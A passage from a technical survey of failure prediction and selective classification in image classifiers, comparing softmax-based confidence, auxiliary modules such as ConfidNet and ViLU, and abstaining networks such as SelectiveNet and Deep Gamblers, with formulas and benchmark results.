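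Tuning the softmax temperature can improve the ranking of errors for some networks. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, choosing the temperature that gave the lowest AURC raised failure AUROC by 8.7 points, most of the gain from normalisation. The gain is small when the MSP already ranks mistakes well, as it does for VGG16 and for the CIFAR networks with ordinary training.

Whether calibration raises or lowers the temperature may explain the rest of the conflict. Cattelan and Silva found that the best temperature for ranking was generally below 1, which reduces the influence of unlikely classes. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1 to become calibrated, so calibrating it can also improve its ranking. An overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, which gives unlikely classes more influence and can make the ranking worse. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but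 it fits both the gain on EfficientNet-V2-XL and the losses on CIFAR.

Fitting the temperature for ranking avoids the problem. Cattelan and Silva measured the average reduction in relative AURC over all 84 networks, counting a network as unchanged if the gain was negligible or negative. The reduction was 0.037 with the temperature fitted for calibration, 0.058 with the temperature chosen for AURC, and 0.069 with normalised logits. If the search includes a temperature of 1, which gives the ordinary MSP, the chosen temperature cannot do worse than the MSP on the images used to select it, but it may do worse on new images if few were used for selection.

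## Auxiliary modules trained to predict the classifier's mistakes

An auxiliary module is an extra network or head that computes a confidence score from the classifier's internal features. It learns the whole score from labelled images, whereas choosing a temperature or an exponent for normalised logits means using such images to tune a single number. The classifier stays fixed, so its accuracy does not change, unlike in systems that train a selection head together with the classifier.

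### The true-class probability

The best-known module of this kind is ConfidNet, which Corbière, Thome and colleagues introduced in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). ConfidNet learns to predict the true-class probability, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the labelled class. This gives it a graded target instead of the more obvious 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a mistake. If a classifier gives a scan probabilities of 0.7 for one tumour type and 0.3 for another, the target is 0.7 if the scan's label is the first type and 0.3 if it is the second. The target equals the MSP when the classifier is correct and is lower than the MSP when it is wrong.

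Because the probabilities of all $K$ classes sum to one, the prediction is always right when the true-class probability is above 1/2 and always wrong when it is below $1/K$. In the first case, the other classes share less than 1/2, so none of them can be the predicted class. In the second, the other classes have an average probability above $1/K$, so at least one of them has a higher probability than the true class.

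When the true-class probability is between $1/K$ and 1/2, where $K$ is the number of classes, the prediction can be correct or wrong. For example, if the first of three classes is the true one, the output (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is a correct prediction and (0.4, 0.6, 0) is a mistake, but both have a true-class probability of 0.4. The ambiguous range widens with the number of classes, from 0.1 to 0.5 for ten classes and from 0.001 to 0.5 for a thousand. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the true-class probabilities of correct predictions and mistakes on CIFAR-10, possibly because overconfident networks rarely give the true class a probability in this range.

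Dividing the target by the MSP removes the ambiguity, because every correct prediction then has a target of exactly 1 and every mistake has a target below 1. Compared with the undivided target, this version had a lower AUPR-Error on CIFAR-10 (48.8% against 49.9%) but a higher one on street-scene segmentation (51.4% against 50.5%), where every pixel is a training example and there are many mistakes.

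The guarantees apply to the target, which can't be computed without the label. In use, the module has no label and can only estimate the target from the image. The small overlap on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence for the method, since anyone with the labels can separate correct predictions from mistakes perfectly by comparing predictions with labels.

Even a perfectly trained module would not rank predictions perfectly. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the target over the labels the image might have. If $p^*_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $p_k(x)$ is the classifier's output, that average is

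$$c(x) = \sum_k p^*_k(x)\,p_k(x).$$

Suppose the classifier's probabilities are accurate, so that $p_k = p^*_k$. An image with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) gets a score of 0.50, and one with (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) gets 0.40. The second prediction ranks lower even though it is more likely to be right. A module trained on the right-or-wrong target would learn the probability that the prediction is right, which is the quantity Chow's rule uses. This target would be better with unlimited data, so the case for the true-class probability depends on how it performs when data are limited.

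### Training ConfidNet

Corbière and colleagues first train the classifier in the usual way and freeze it. ConfidNet then takes the features from the classifier's penultimate layer and passes them through five fully connected layers. A final sigmoid function keeps the output $\hat c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat c(x_i) - p_{y_i}(x_i)\big)^2,$$

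where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the frozen classifier's probability for the labelled class of image $i$.

The second stage of training fine-tunes ConfidNet together with a copy of the encoder, the part of the classifier that computes the features. A lower learning rate and the removal of dropout are meant to keep the copy close to the original. The classifier still uses the original encoder for its predictions, so each image has to pass through two encoders.

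The results, in percent, were:

| Dataset and network | AUPR-Error, MSP | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet | Failure AUROC, MSP | Failure AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7 | 57.4 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers), small network | 48.2 | 50.7 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 91.5 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 86.3 |

ConfidNet beat the MSP in every comparison, but except on the simplest network, the gains in AUROC were well under one percentage point. The CIFAR-10 classifier made 781 mistakes on 10,000 test images. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions, the MSP would accept 371 of these mistakes and ConfidNet 351.

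Corbière, Thome and colleagues repeated the tests over five runs in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020). On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet raised failure AUROC from the MSP's 91.2% to 92.1%, with standard deviations of about 0.3 points, and improved AURC from 0.0127 to 0.0118. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet's AURC of 0.1085 was better than the MSP's 0.1132 but worse than Monte Carlo dropout's 0.1014, consistent with later findings by Jaeger and colleagues.

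Much of ConfidNet's gain on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, came from the second encoder. Without it, ConfidNet's AUPR-Error in the 2020 tests was 71.3%, the same as the MSP's. Fine-tuning this second copy of the encoder raised it to 73.6%. Corbière and colleagues report that ConfidNet also predicted failures better than an ensemble of two classifiers, which a team with enough compute for two encoders could run instead.

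### Too few mistakes to learn from

An accurate classifier makes few mistakes for the module to learn from, and classifiers are usually most accurate on their training images. Corbière and colleagues name the small number of training errors as a limitation of their method.

The module can instead be trained on held-out images, which the classifier has not fitted, but this leaves fewer images for training the classifier. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data, its AUPR-Error on MNIST with the one-hidden-layer network fell from 59.7% to 38.2%, below the MSP's 47.3%. The classifier was right on more than 97% of the images, so a held-out set of 6,000 contained fewer than 180 mistakes for ConfidNet to learn from.

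On CIFAR-10 the loss was under one point, and on CIFAR-100 the held-out images worked as well as the full training set (73.8% against 73.6%). The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of the held-out ones. That is about 2,000 mistakes among 45,000 training images and 1,700 among 5,000 held-out images, so the smaller set had nearly as many mistakes to learn from.

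The same shortage may explain why the graded target worked better than the simple one. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues obtained an AUPR-Error of 49.9% with squared error on the true-class probability, 48.0% with binary cross-entropy on right-or-wrong labels, and 47.8% with a focal version of that loss. A loss that directly compares the ranks of correct and wrong predictions reached 44.0%, which was worse than the MSP. They attribute the graded target's advantage to the information it carries even when the prediction is right. An image classified correctly with a probability of 0.55 has a different target from one classified correctly with 0.99, whereas the other losses treat both as "right".

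The graded target also has a drawback when mistakes are rare. If the classifier is right on 99% of its training images, the target equals the MSP on all of those correct images, so the module mostly learns to reproduce the score it should improve on.

Giving mistakes more weight or sampling them more often is the standard remedy for such an imbalance, but it helped little when Qu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested it on ConfidNet in *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*. On CIFAR-10, either method changed AUPR-Error by less than 0.2 points. On MNIST with a small convolutional network, AUPR-Error fell from 45.9% to 31.7% with reweighting and to 33.6% with resampling, both below the MSP's 35.1%. Both methods reuse the same few mistakes, which the module may memorise.

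### The steep slope loss on ImageNet

In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) moved the problem to ImageNet. They used a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a ResNet-50 as classifiers, and a second copy of one of these networks as the module. With the earlier losses, the module accepted almost every prediction at its default threshold of 0.5.

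Flagging no mistakes at the default threshold would be harmless by itself, because a user can move the threshold. ConfidNet also flagged none at its default threshold on CIFAR-10, though its AUROC was 92%. On ImageNet, however, the modules were poor at ranking mistakes apart from correct predictions. With transformers as both classifier and module, failure AUROC was 51.6% for binary cross-entropy, 52.4% for focal loss and 60.1% for the true-class probability.

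Luo and colleagues designed a loss that penalises confident errors of the module steeply but never without limit. Let $z$ be the module's raw output, positive for "right" and negative for "wrong", and let $u = z/(1+|z|)$, which squeezes $z$ into the range from −1 to 1. The loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} e^{-\alpha^+ u} - e^{-\alpha^+} & \text{if the classifier is right,} \\ e^{\alpha^- u} - e^{-\alpha^-} & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

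(The formula printed in the paper has the signs of $u$ reversed, which contradicts its description of the loss.) The constants $\alpha^+$ and $\alpha^-$ set how steep each curve is. For the transformer module, Luo and colleagues set them to 1 and 3. An output of $z = 1$ then has a loss of 0.24 if the classifier is right and 4.43 if it is wrong. The largest possible loss is about 2.4 on a correct prediction and 20 on a mistake, so overlooked mistakes dominate the training. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few examples the module cannot fit can have a very large loss.

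The steep slope loss raised AUROC from 60.1% to 73.7% for the transformer, and from 62.7% to 67.9% when ResNet-50 was both the classifier and the module. A weaker module, ResNet-50, reached only 64.3% on the transformer's predictions. On CIFAR-10, the gain over the true-class probability was 0.1 points.

Luo and colleagues also report that AUPR-Error fell from 15.8% with cross-entropy to 10.3% with the steep slope loss, and attribute this to how many mistakes each module accepts at the default threshold. But AUPR-Error depends only on the order of the scores, so the threshold can't affect it. With the transformer's error rate of 16.1%, any score with an AUROC of 73.7% must have an AUPR-Error of at least about 24%, which is above both reported values. The most likely explanation is that they computed this metric with the ranking reversed, in which case the fall indicates better ranking.

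A more serious problem is that Luo and colleagues' ImageNet comparison has no MSP baseline. In Shin and Kim's tests, the MSP alone reached roughly 87% to 88% with ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. Shin and Kim used different trained copies of these networks, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of more than ten points. The steep slope loss improved a bad module, but the module was probably still much worse than the MSP, which needs no training.

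### Rehearsing on virtual test sets

Qu and colleagues tried to make the module less dependent on the particular mix of images it was trained on. Each training step uses two batches with deliberately different make-up, a virtual training set and a virtual test set. If $\phi$ are the module's weights and $\alpha$ is a step size, the method

1. takes a trial step on the virtual training set, $\phi' = \phi - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\phi)$;
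2. measures the loss of the trial weights on the virtual test set, $L_{\text{test}}(\phi')$;
3. discards the trial weights and updates $\phi$ to reduce $L_{\text{train}}(\phi) + L_{\text{test}}(\phi')$.

For a small step, the second term is approximately

$$L_{\text{test}}(\phi') \approx L_{\text{test}}(\phi) - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}(\phi)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\phi).$$

The last product is large when the two gradients point in the same direction. Training therefore favours weights where a step that helps on one batch also helps on the other, and discourages the module from learning patterns specific to one batch.

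The two batches differ in one of two ways. In odd-numbered steps, Qu and colleagues draw a random percentage between 0 and 100 and fill the virtual test set with that share of correct predictions, so it often contains many mistakes. In even-numbered steps, they group the images into six clusters by visual style, using the mean and spread of the network's feature maps, and take the two batches from different clusters.

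On CIFAR-10, applying the method to ConfidNet raised AUROC from 92.12% to 92.26% and AUPR-Error from 49.9% to 50.3%. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviations across runs in the 2020 ConfidNet tests. On ImageNet, adding it to the steep slope loss raised AUROC from 73.7% to 78.6%, a real improvement, but still well below the MSP figures from Shin and Kim.

The clearest evidence that the trial step matters comes from another task, estimating the distance to each point in a street photograph. An existing module had an AUROC of 0.849. Training it on the two batches together without a trial step gave 0.867, and the full method gave 0.933. In one of the datasets for this task, 99.8% of the training predictions were correct, so the imbalance was severe, and the test conditions included fog and rain. The method may therefore be worth its extra computation mainly where the conditions of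 training and use differ greatly.

### ViLU: learning from a classifier that makes many mistakes

Vision-language models, by contrast, make many errors that an auxiliary module can learn from. CLIP, a widely used one, was trained on images and their captions. It turns images and text into vectors in the same space, and can classify an image by comparing its vector with that of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class. A softmax over these similarities gives class probabilities, and the largest is the MSP. CLIP can do this without training on the dataset in question, but its accuracy averaged only 62.7% across the 13 labelled image datasets tested in *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025).

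ViLU gives a small network three inputs: the image vector, the text vector of the predicted class, and a weighted average of the text vectors of all the candidate classes. An attention mechanism sets the weights according to the image, so that the average reflects the classes most relevant to it. The network outputs a probability $\hat y$ that the prediction is wrong. With $y = 1$ for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, the loss for one image is

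$$-\big[w\,y\ln\hat y + (1-y)\ln(1-\hat y)\big], \qquad w = \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{\text{correct predictions in the batch}}{\text{mistakes in the batch}}\Big).$$

At CLIP's average accuracy, $w$ is about 1, so the two kinds of example count equally. At 99% accuracy, $w$ would be 4.6, far less than the 99 needed to balance them fully.

The table gives failure AUROC in percent. The module in the third column receives only the image vector, as ConfidNet-style modules do. In the last row, the candidates are free-text captions, so they change from batch to batch.

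| Dataset | MSP | Image-only module | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet | 80.8 | 78.7 | 89.5 |
| CC12M (captions) | 88.8 | 74.4 | 95.2 |

Averaged over the 13 labelled datasets, FPR95 was about 30% for ViLU and 71% for the MSP, a much larger improvement than ConfidNet's. On ImageNet, most of the gain over the image-only module came from adding the text vector of the predicted class, which raised AUROC from 78.7% to 88.8%. The weighted average of all the classes added another 0.7 points. With captions, where the candidates keep changing, the weighted average added more than six points.

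ViLU also reversed ConfidNet's finding about the loss. Lafon and colleagues compared their right-or-wrong target with the earlier approach, predicting the model's loss by squared error. On ImageNet, the right-or-wrong target had an AUROC of 88.6% without weighting and 89.5% with it, compared with 84.8% and 85.7% for squared error. A plausible reason is that when more than a third of the examples are mistakes, the module can learn the probability of being right directly and no longer needs a graded target to make up for a shortage of mistakes. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

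The comparison with the MSP somewhat favors ViLU, because ViLU learns from labels that CLIP has never used. A module with those labels can in effect learn a better classifier for the dataset and flag the images on which CLIP disagrees with it. This would explain why even the image-only module did so well on CIFAR-10. The same labels could instead improve CLIP's predictions, but Lafon and colleagues do not compare the two uses. ViLU needs only a modest number of labels, however, and on ImageNet 2.5% of the training data was enough for it to beat the MSP.

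Without labels from the target dataset, most of ViLU's advantage over the MSP disappears. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on CC12M captions and applied it unchanged to 12 labelled datasets. Its average FPR95 was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for the MSP. In their results, ViLU was worse than the MSP on four of the datasets, although they describe it as better on all 12. On one of the four, a dataset of car models, its FPR95 was 84.1%, compared with 73.4% for the MSP.

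### Segmentation and a probe of a 3D model

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, and a failure predictor can score each connected region of the result. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted a region as failed if it overlapped no true region of the same class. They compared an adapted version of MetaSeg, which predicts failures from a region's size and the spread of its class probabilities, with a simpler logistic model.

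In one test, MetaSeg had a higher AUROC than the simpler model (0.842 against 0.838). But when the system kept the most trusted 90% of regions in each image, 24.7% of the kept regions were failures with MetaSeg, compared with 24.5% with the simpler model. AUROC pools the regions of all images, while the failure rate gives each image equal weight and depends on how regions are ranked near one cut-off, so a model can do better on one measure and worse on the other. Across twelve combinations of network and image set, MetaSeg clearly increased failures relative to the simpler model in ten and never clearly reduced them.

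MetaSeg beat a third ranking in all twelve cases, but that ranking was a weak baseline. It used the entropy of the simpler model's failure probability, which is the same for a region with a 90% chance of failure as for one with a 10% chance. The ranking therefore doesn't separate likely failures from likely successes. A new module should have to beat the best score already available, at the coverage the system will use.

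Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, tested the same mechanism on VGGT, which reconstructs 3D scenes and is not a classifier. From two photographs, VGGT estimates where the cameras stood relative to each other. It was badly wrong on 35% of 903 deliberately difficult pairs. They froze VGGT and trained a linear probe, a logistic regression on its internal features, to predict these failures. They always tested the probe on categories of scene missing from the probe's training data.

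The probe's AUROC was 93.5%, compared with 79.7% for VGGT's own confidence and 77.7% for a classifier trained on everything VGGT outputs. On the half of the pairs that each score ranked as most reliable, the failure rate was 3.8% for the probe and 12.4% for VGGT's confidence. The features evidently contain information about failures that the outputs lack. However, the size of the gap does not carry over to image classifiers, because VGGT's confidence describes individual points in the scene and was not designed to assess camera positions, whereas an image classifier's MSP directly estimates whether the class is right.

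The probes' AUROC depended heavily on the layer. It never exceeded 65% in the layers that process each photograph separately. In the layers that combine the two photographs, it stayed near that level at first, then rose from 69% to 93% within four blocks.

The probe also detected only the kind of failure it was trained on. Without retraining, it detected large rotation errors on photographs of landmarks with an AUROC of 97.5%, though there were only 22 such errors. On indoor scenes, its AUROC for pose errors was 44% to 48%, slightly worse than chance. Most failures there came from cameras so close together that the direction between them was hard to determine. A new probe trained on indoor scenes reached about 91% on the same failures.

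## Networks trained with an option to abstain

SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training (2019–2020) train the classifier and its abstention score together, whereas an auxiliary module scores a classifier that is already fixed. In their original tests, all three generally had a lower selective risk than an ordinary network using the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In later tests, these networks usually did even better when their own MSP replaced the learned abstention score.

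### SelectiveNet

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) argue that a network that will answer only some inputs should be trained for those inputs. They compare such a network to a student who must answer five of ten exam questions and prepares only the five easiest topics.

SelectiveNet has a shared body, which turns an image into features, and three output heads. The prediction head gives class probabilities. The selection head gives the confidence score, a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The auxiliary head also predicts the class but is used only in training.

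For $m$ training images with classification losses $\ell_i$ and selection scores $g_i$, the training coverage is the average score, $\hat\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i g_i$. With a target coverage of $c$, the selective loss is

$$L_{\text{sel}} = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g_i} + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \hat\phi)^2.$$

The first term is the average loss weighted by the selection scores, and the second penalises coverage below the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\lambda$ to 32.

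Suppose the target coverage is 0.7 and there are two images, with losses of 0.1 and 2.0. If both have a selection score of 0.9, the selective loss is 1.05. Lowering the second score to 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.78 and coverage to 0.7, which still meets the target. Lowering it further to 0.3 reduces the first term to 0.58, but coverage falls to 0.6 and the penalty adds 0.32, for a total of 0.90.

The auxiliary head has an ordinary classification loss on all the images, so the shared body learns from every image throughout training. The full training loss is the average of this loss and the selective loss. Without the auxiliary head, the network would concentrate on a fraction $c$ of the images before it had learned useful basic features, and could settle on the wrong ones.

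After training, the network is meant to answer when $g$ is above 0.5, but this threshold does not give the target coverage. A network trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10 answered 77% of the test images, and one trained for 95% answered 91%. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset the threshold using held-out images, which do not need labels.

Because the target $c$ is part of the loss, the method prescribes a separate training run for each coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested each network at coverages it was not trained for. These are some of the selective risks on CIFAR-10, in percent, with the MSP of an ordinary network for comparison:

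| Network | 70% coverage | 80% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet trained for 70% | 0.32 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| SelectiveNet trained for 80% | 0.34 | 0.86 | 2.40 |
| SelectiveNet trained for 90% | 0.51 | 0.79 | 2.43 |
| Ordinary network, MSP | 0.42 | 1.05 | 2.89 |

The evidence for training a separate network for each coverage is weak. The network trained for a given coverage had the lowest risk at only one of the five coverages tested, 75%. Most of the other differences were small, but the network trained for 90% coverage was clearly worse at 70%, where it also did worse than the MSP.

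The form of the loss may explain this. Its first term falls when the score goes up for images with below-average loss and down for images with above-average loss, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1. This separates images to accept from images to reject but does little to rank the accepted images, and a user who later wants much lower coverage needs that ranking.

### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, add one extra output to an ordinary classifier and change the loss. They treat classification as a horse race in which the gambler may keep some money back. The network's outputs sum to one, as usual. The output $b_k$ is the share of the money bet on class $k$, and the extra output $b_0$ is the share kept in reserve. A bet on the true class $y$ pays $o$ times the stake, all other bets are lost, and the reserve keeps its value. The loss is the negative logarithm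 of the money left afterwards:

$$L = -\ln\,(o\,b_y + b_0)$$

The logarithm makes reckless bets expensive. A network that bets everything on the wrong class ends with nothing, and its loss is infinite.

Liu and colleagues show that only payoffs between 1 and the number of classes make the choice interesting. With a lower payoff it is best to keep everything, and with a higher one it is best to keep nothing. Within that range, the network should bet only if some class has a true probability above $1/o$. To see why, start with everything in reserve, so that the final amount is 1 whatever happens. Now move a small share $\varepsilon$ to class $k$, which has true probability $p_k$. The final amount becomes $1 + (o-1)\varepsilon$ if $k$ is the true class and $1-\varepsilon$ otherwise. Since $\ln(1+u) \approx u$ for small $u$, the expected logarithm changes by about

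$$p_k(o-1)\varepsilon - (1-p_k)\varepsilon = (o\,p_k - 1)\,\varepsilon.$$

This is positive only when $p_k > 1/o$. If no class is that probable, no small bet or combination of small bets helps. Large bets cannot help either, because the expected logarithm is a concave function of the bets, so a point that no small change improves is the overall maximum. The threshold $1/o$ matches Chow's rule with an abstention cost of $c = 1 - 1/o$.

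With $o = 2$, the network should bet only when a class has a probability $p$ above 1/2, and at most one class can exceed 1/2. A bet of $b$ on that class leaves $1+b$ if the class is right and $1-b$ if it is wrong, so the expected logarithm of the amount left is $p\ln(1+b) + (1-p)\ln(1-b)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = 2p - 1$. At a probability of 0.6 the network should bet 0.2 and keep 0.8, and at 0.95 it should bet 0.9 and keep 0.1.

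The ideal reserve is therefore $2 - 2p$, which ranks inputs in the same order as $p$, except that all inputs with $p$ at or below 1/2 are tied. A perfectly trained abstention score would contain no information beyond that in a perfect MSP. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best reserve can be calculated from the class probabilities without training, but argue that the real benefit of the loss is that the network learns better features.

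They set the threshold on $b_0$ using held-out images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead gives a fixed rule of answering when $o$ times the largest bet exceeds the reserve. With ideal bets and $o = 2$, this means answering when $p$ is above 2/3, which is stricter than betting whenever $p$ is above 1/2.

The loss can also lead a network to abstain on every image, as happened on CIFAR-10 with payoffs $o$ below 6.3. This is probably because an untrained network cannot tell the ten classes apart, so any class it picks has about a 0.1 chance of being correct. That chance is below $1/o$ for any payoff under 10, so abstaining is at first the best strategy. For payoffs below 6.3, Liu and colleagues trained with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs and then switched to their own loss.

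The best payoff $o$ on CIFAR-10 was 2.2, which Liu and colleagues found by trying 40 values from 2 to 9.8 in steps of 0.2. They count using one network for every coverage as an advantage over SelectiveNet, but the saving in training runs depends on knowing a good value of $o$ in advance.

For photographs of cats and dogs, the best single network used $o = 2$. With two classes and this payoff, the final amount is 1 plus the bet on the true class minus the bet on the other. The loss therefore depends only on the difference between the two bets and does not determine how much to keep in reserve. Any useful abstention score must come from the course of training rather than from the minimum of the loss.

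### Self-adaptive training

Deep Gamblers gives the network no direct signal about which training images should go to the extra class. *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) adds one, using the network's own predictions during training.

Huang and colleagues first developed the method for training sets with wrong labels. Networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so a running average of a network's predictions can reveal suspect labels. When they randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the running average gave the true class the highest probability for 94.6% of the training images.

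For selective classification, each training image has a running average $t$ of the probability the network gives to its label. It starts at 1 and changes each time the network processes the image:

$$t \leftarrow \alpha\,t + (1-\alpha)\,p_y$$

With $p_0$ as the probability of the extra class, the loss is

$$L = -\big[\,t\ln p_y + (1-t)\ln p_0\,\big].$$

At first $t = 1$, so the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. $t$ stays close to 1 for images that the network learns quickly. If the network keeps giving an image's label a low probability, $t$ falls and the loss increasingly rewards abstention. For a fixed $t$, the loss is lowest when $p_y = t$ and $p_0 = 1-t$.

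The journal version, *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), uses $\alpha = 0.99$ and trains for 300 epochs. If the label's probability $p_y$ stayed at 0.1 for 100 epochs, $t$ would fall to 0.43, and the extra class would have 57% of the weight in the loss. Once $p_y$ and $t$ agree, the loss no longer favors raising or lowering $p_y$, so the final score probably reflects how quickly the network learned similar images. Rabanser's checkpoint score uses a related signal without changing the training.

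The table combines the published selective risks on CIFAR-10, in percent. All the networks used the VGG-16 design.

| Coverage | Ordinary network, MSP | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

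Huang and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% over earlier methods, but the largest relative gains involve very few images. At 80% coverage on cats and dogs, self-adaptive training had a risk of 0.15% and SelectiveNet 0.35%, or 6 and 14 mistakes among 4,000 accepted images. The journal version adds results on house numbers, where the gain at 95% coverage is calculated from more mistakes. Self-adaptive training had a risk of 0.96% and the MSP 1.39%.

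The last two methods also made the classifier more accurate, which accounts for much of their advantage. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the ordinary network made 679 mistakes and Deep Gamblers made 612. At 90% coverage, 260 and 197 of these remained. Rejecting 1,000 images had therefore removed 419 mistakes when the MSP was used and 415 when the abstention score of Deep Gamblers was used. For self-adaptive training the number was 431. Deep Gamblers removed a larger share of its own mistakes (68% against 62%) because it had fewer to begin with, but it made 67 fewer mistakes than the ordinary network at full coverage and 63 fewer at 90%.

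SelectiveNet cannot be checked in this way because Geifman and El-Yaniv do not report how accurate the networks trained for lower coverages were on all the images. At full coverage, they list the same risk, 6.79%, for SelectiveNet and the ordinary network.

### Using the MSP of a network trained to abstain

These comparisons all used the MSP of an ordinary network as the baseline and never applied the MSP to the new networks, so a better classifier could look like a better abstention score. Liu and colleagues came close to noticing this when they applied the MSP to a Deep Gamblers network for handwritten digits and found that it rejected almost the same images as the abstention score.

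Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, trained networks with the existing methods and then discarded the abstention score. For SelectiveNet, this means ignoring the selection head. For a network with an extra class, it means dropping the extra logit and applying the softmax to the rest. They then ranked the test images by MSP instead. This lowered selective risk by a significant margin on every dataset and at every coverage they tried, with no additional computation. They concluded that the earlier methods had succeeded because they produced classifiers that generalise better, not because of their abstention scores.

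Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, repeated the comparison for SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers. They used CIFAR-100, Stanford Cars and ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. These are the selective risks at 50% coverage, in percent:

| Dataset | SelectiveNet, own score | SelectiveNet, MSP | Deep Gamblers, own score | Deep Gamblers, MSP |
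|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10.38 | 4.18 | 13.54 | 4.40 |
| ImageNet-100 | 5.51 | 4.51 | 18.85 | 6.17 |
| Stanford Cars | 15.53 | 15.43 | 21.76 | 14.42 |

The MSP had lower risk than the learned score in 48 of 54 comparisons across both methods, the three datasets and nine coverages from 10% to 90%. The learned score had lower risk in five, four of them on Stanford Cars, and one was a tie.

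Some of the gaps are so large that they probably reflect the settings as much as the methods. On ImageNet-100, the abstention score of Deep Gamblers lowered the risk only from 20.8% at full coverage to 17.5% at 10% coverage, so it barely distinguished mistakes from correct predictions. Mishra and colleagues attribute a similar failure on CIFAR-100 to overfitting. A badly chosen payoff $o$ could have the same effect. Liu and colleagues had warned that a high $o$ makes the abstention score so small that numerical errors disturb it.

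According to Mishra and colleagues, SelectiveNet's selection head learns to give low scores to images with a high loss, but a network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly has few such images left. The selection head then cannot learn which new images will be hard. ConfidNet has the same shortage of mistakes to learn from. The MSP avoids this problem because it needs no separate training on mistakes.

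The newer results give weaker support to the other half of Feng and colleagues' explanation, that these methods produce better classifiers. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, Mishra and colleagues report error rates at full coverage of 22.3% for an ordinary network and 21.7% for both SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers. In another table for the same dataset, SelectiveNet has an error rate of 22.1% and Deep Gamblers 22.4%, which leaves almost no gain. On ImageNet-100, SelectiveNet improved on the ordinary network by 0.7 points and Deep Gamblers by 1.0.

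Feng and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that penalises the entropy $H$ of the class probabilities:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L + \beta H$$

The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, where the network learns to make definite predictions on unlabelled training images. The entropy term pushes the top logit up by $\beta\,p_1(H + \ln p_1)$, where $p_1$ is the MSP. With two classes, the push is $0.22\beta$ at an MSP of 0.8 and $0.10\beta$ at 0.6, so it tends to widen the gap between moderately confident predictions and doubtful ones. Label smoothing, which damages the ranking, does the opposite and pulls probabilities towards equality. However, the entropy term does not depend on the label, so it also raises the confidence of wrong predictions.

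Feng and colleagues found that the entropy term improved existing methods and that combining it with MSP gave the best results published at that point. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) therefore includes, as a separate method, a network trained with SelectiveNet's loss and the entropy term but with its predictions ranked by MSP.

### SYNC loss

If the MSP ranks mistakes better than the selection head does, the selection head could learn from it. This is the purpose of the SYNC loss, which Mishra and colleagues proposed in February 2026. They keep SelectiveNet's three heads and add a term to the selective loss:

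$$L_{\text{SYNC}} = L_{\text{sel}} + \mu\,\big(g - \text{MSP}^{\gamma}\big)^2$$

The term is averaged over the training images, and $\mu$ sets its weight. It pulls the selection score and a power of the MSP towards each other. The exponent $\gamma$ changes the scale of the target. For example, an MSP of 0.81 becomes a target of 0.90 with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.59 with $\gamma = 2.5$. The exponent does not change the order, so a selection head that matched its target perfectly would rank images exactly as the MSP does. Any advantage over the MSP has to come from the rest of the loss or from the head's failure to match its target.

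The new term lowered the selection head's selective risk at 50% coverage from 10.38% with SelectiveNet to 3.96% with SYNC on CIFAR-100, and from 5.51% to 3.25% on ImageNet-100. On Stanford Cars, the risk changed from 15.53% to 15.26%, well within the variation between runs.

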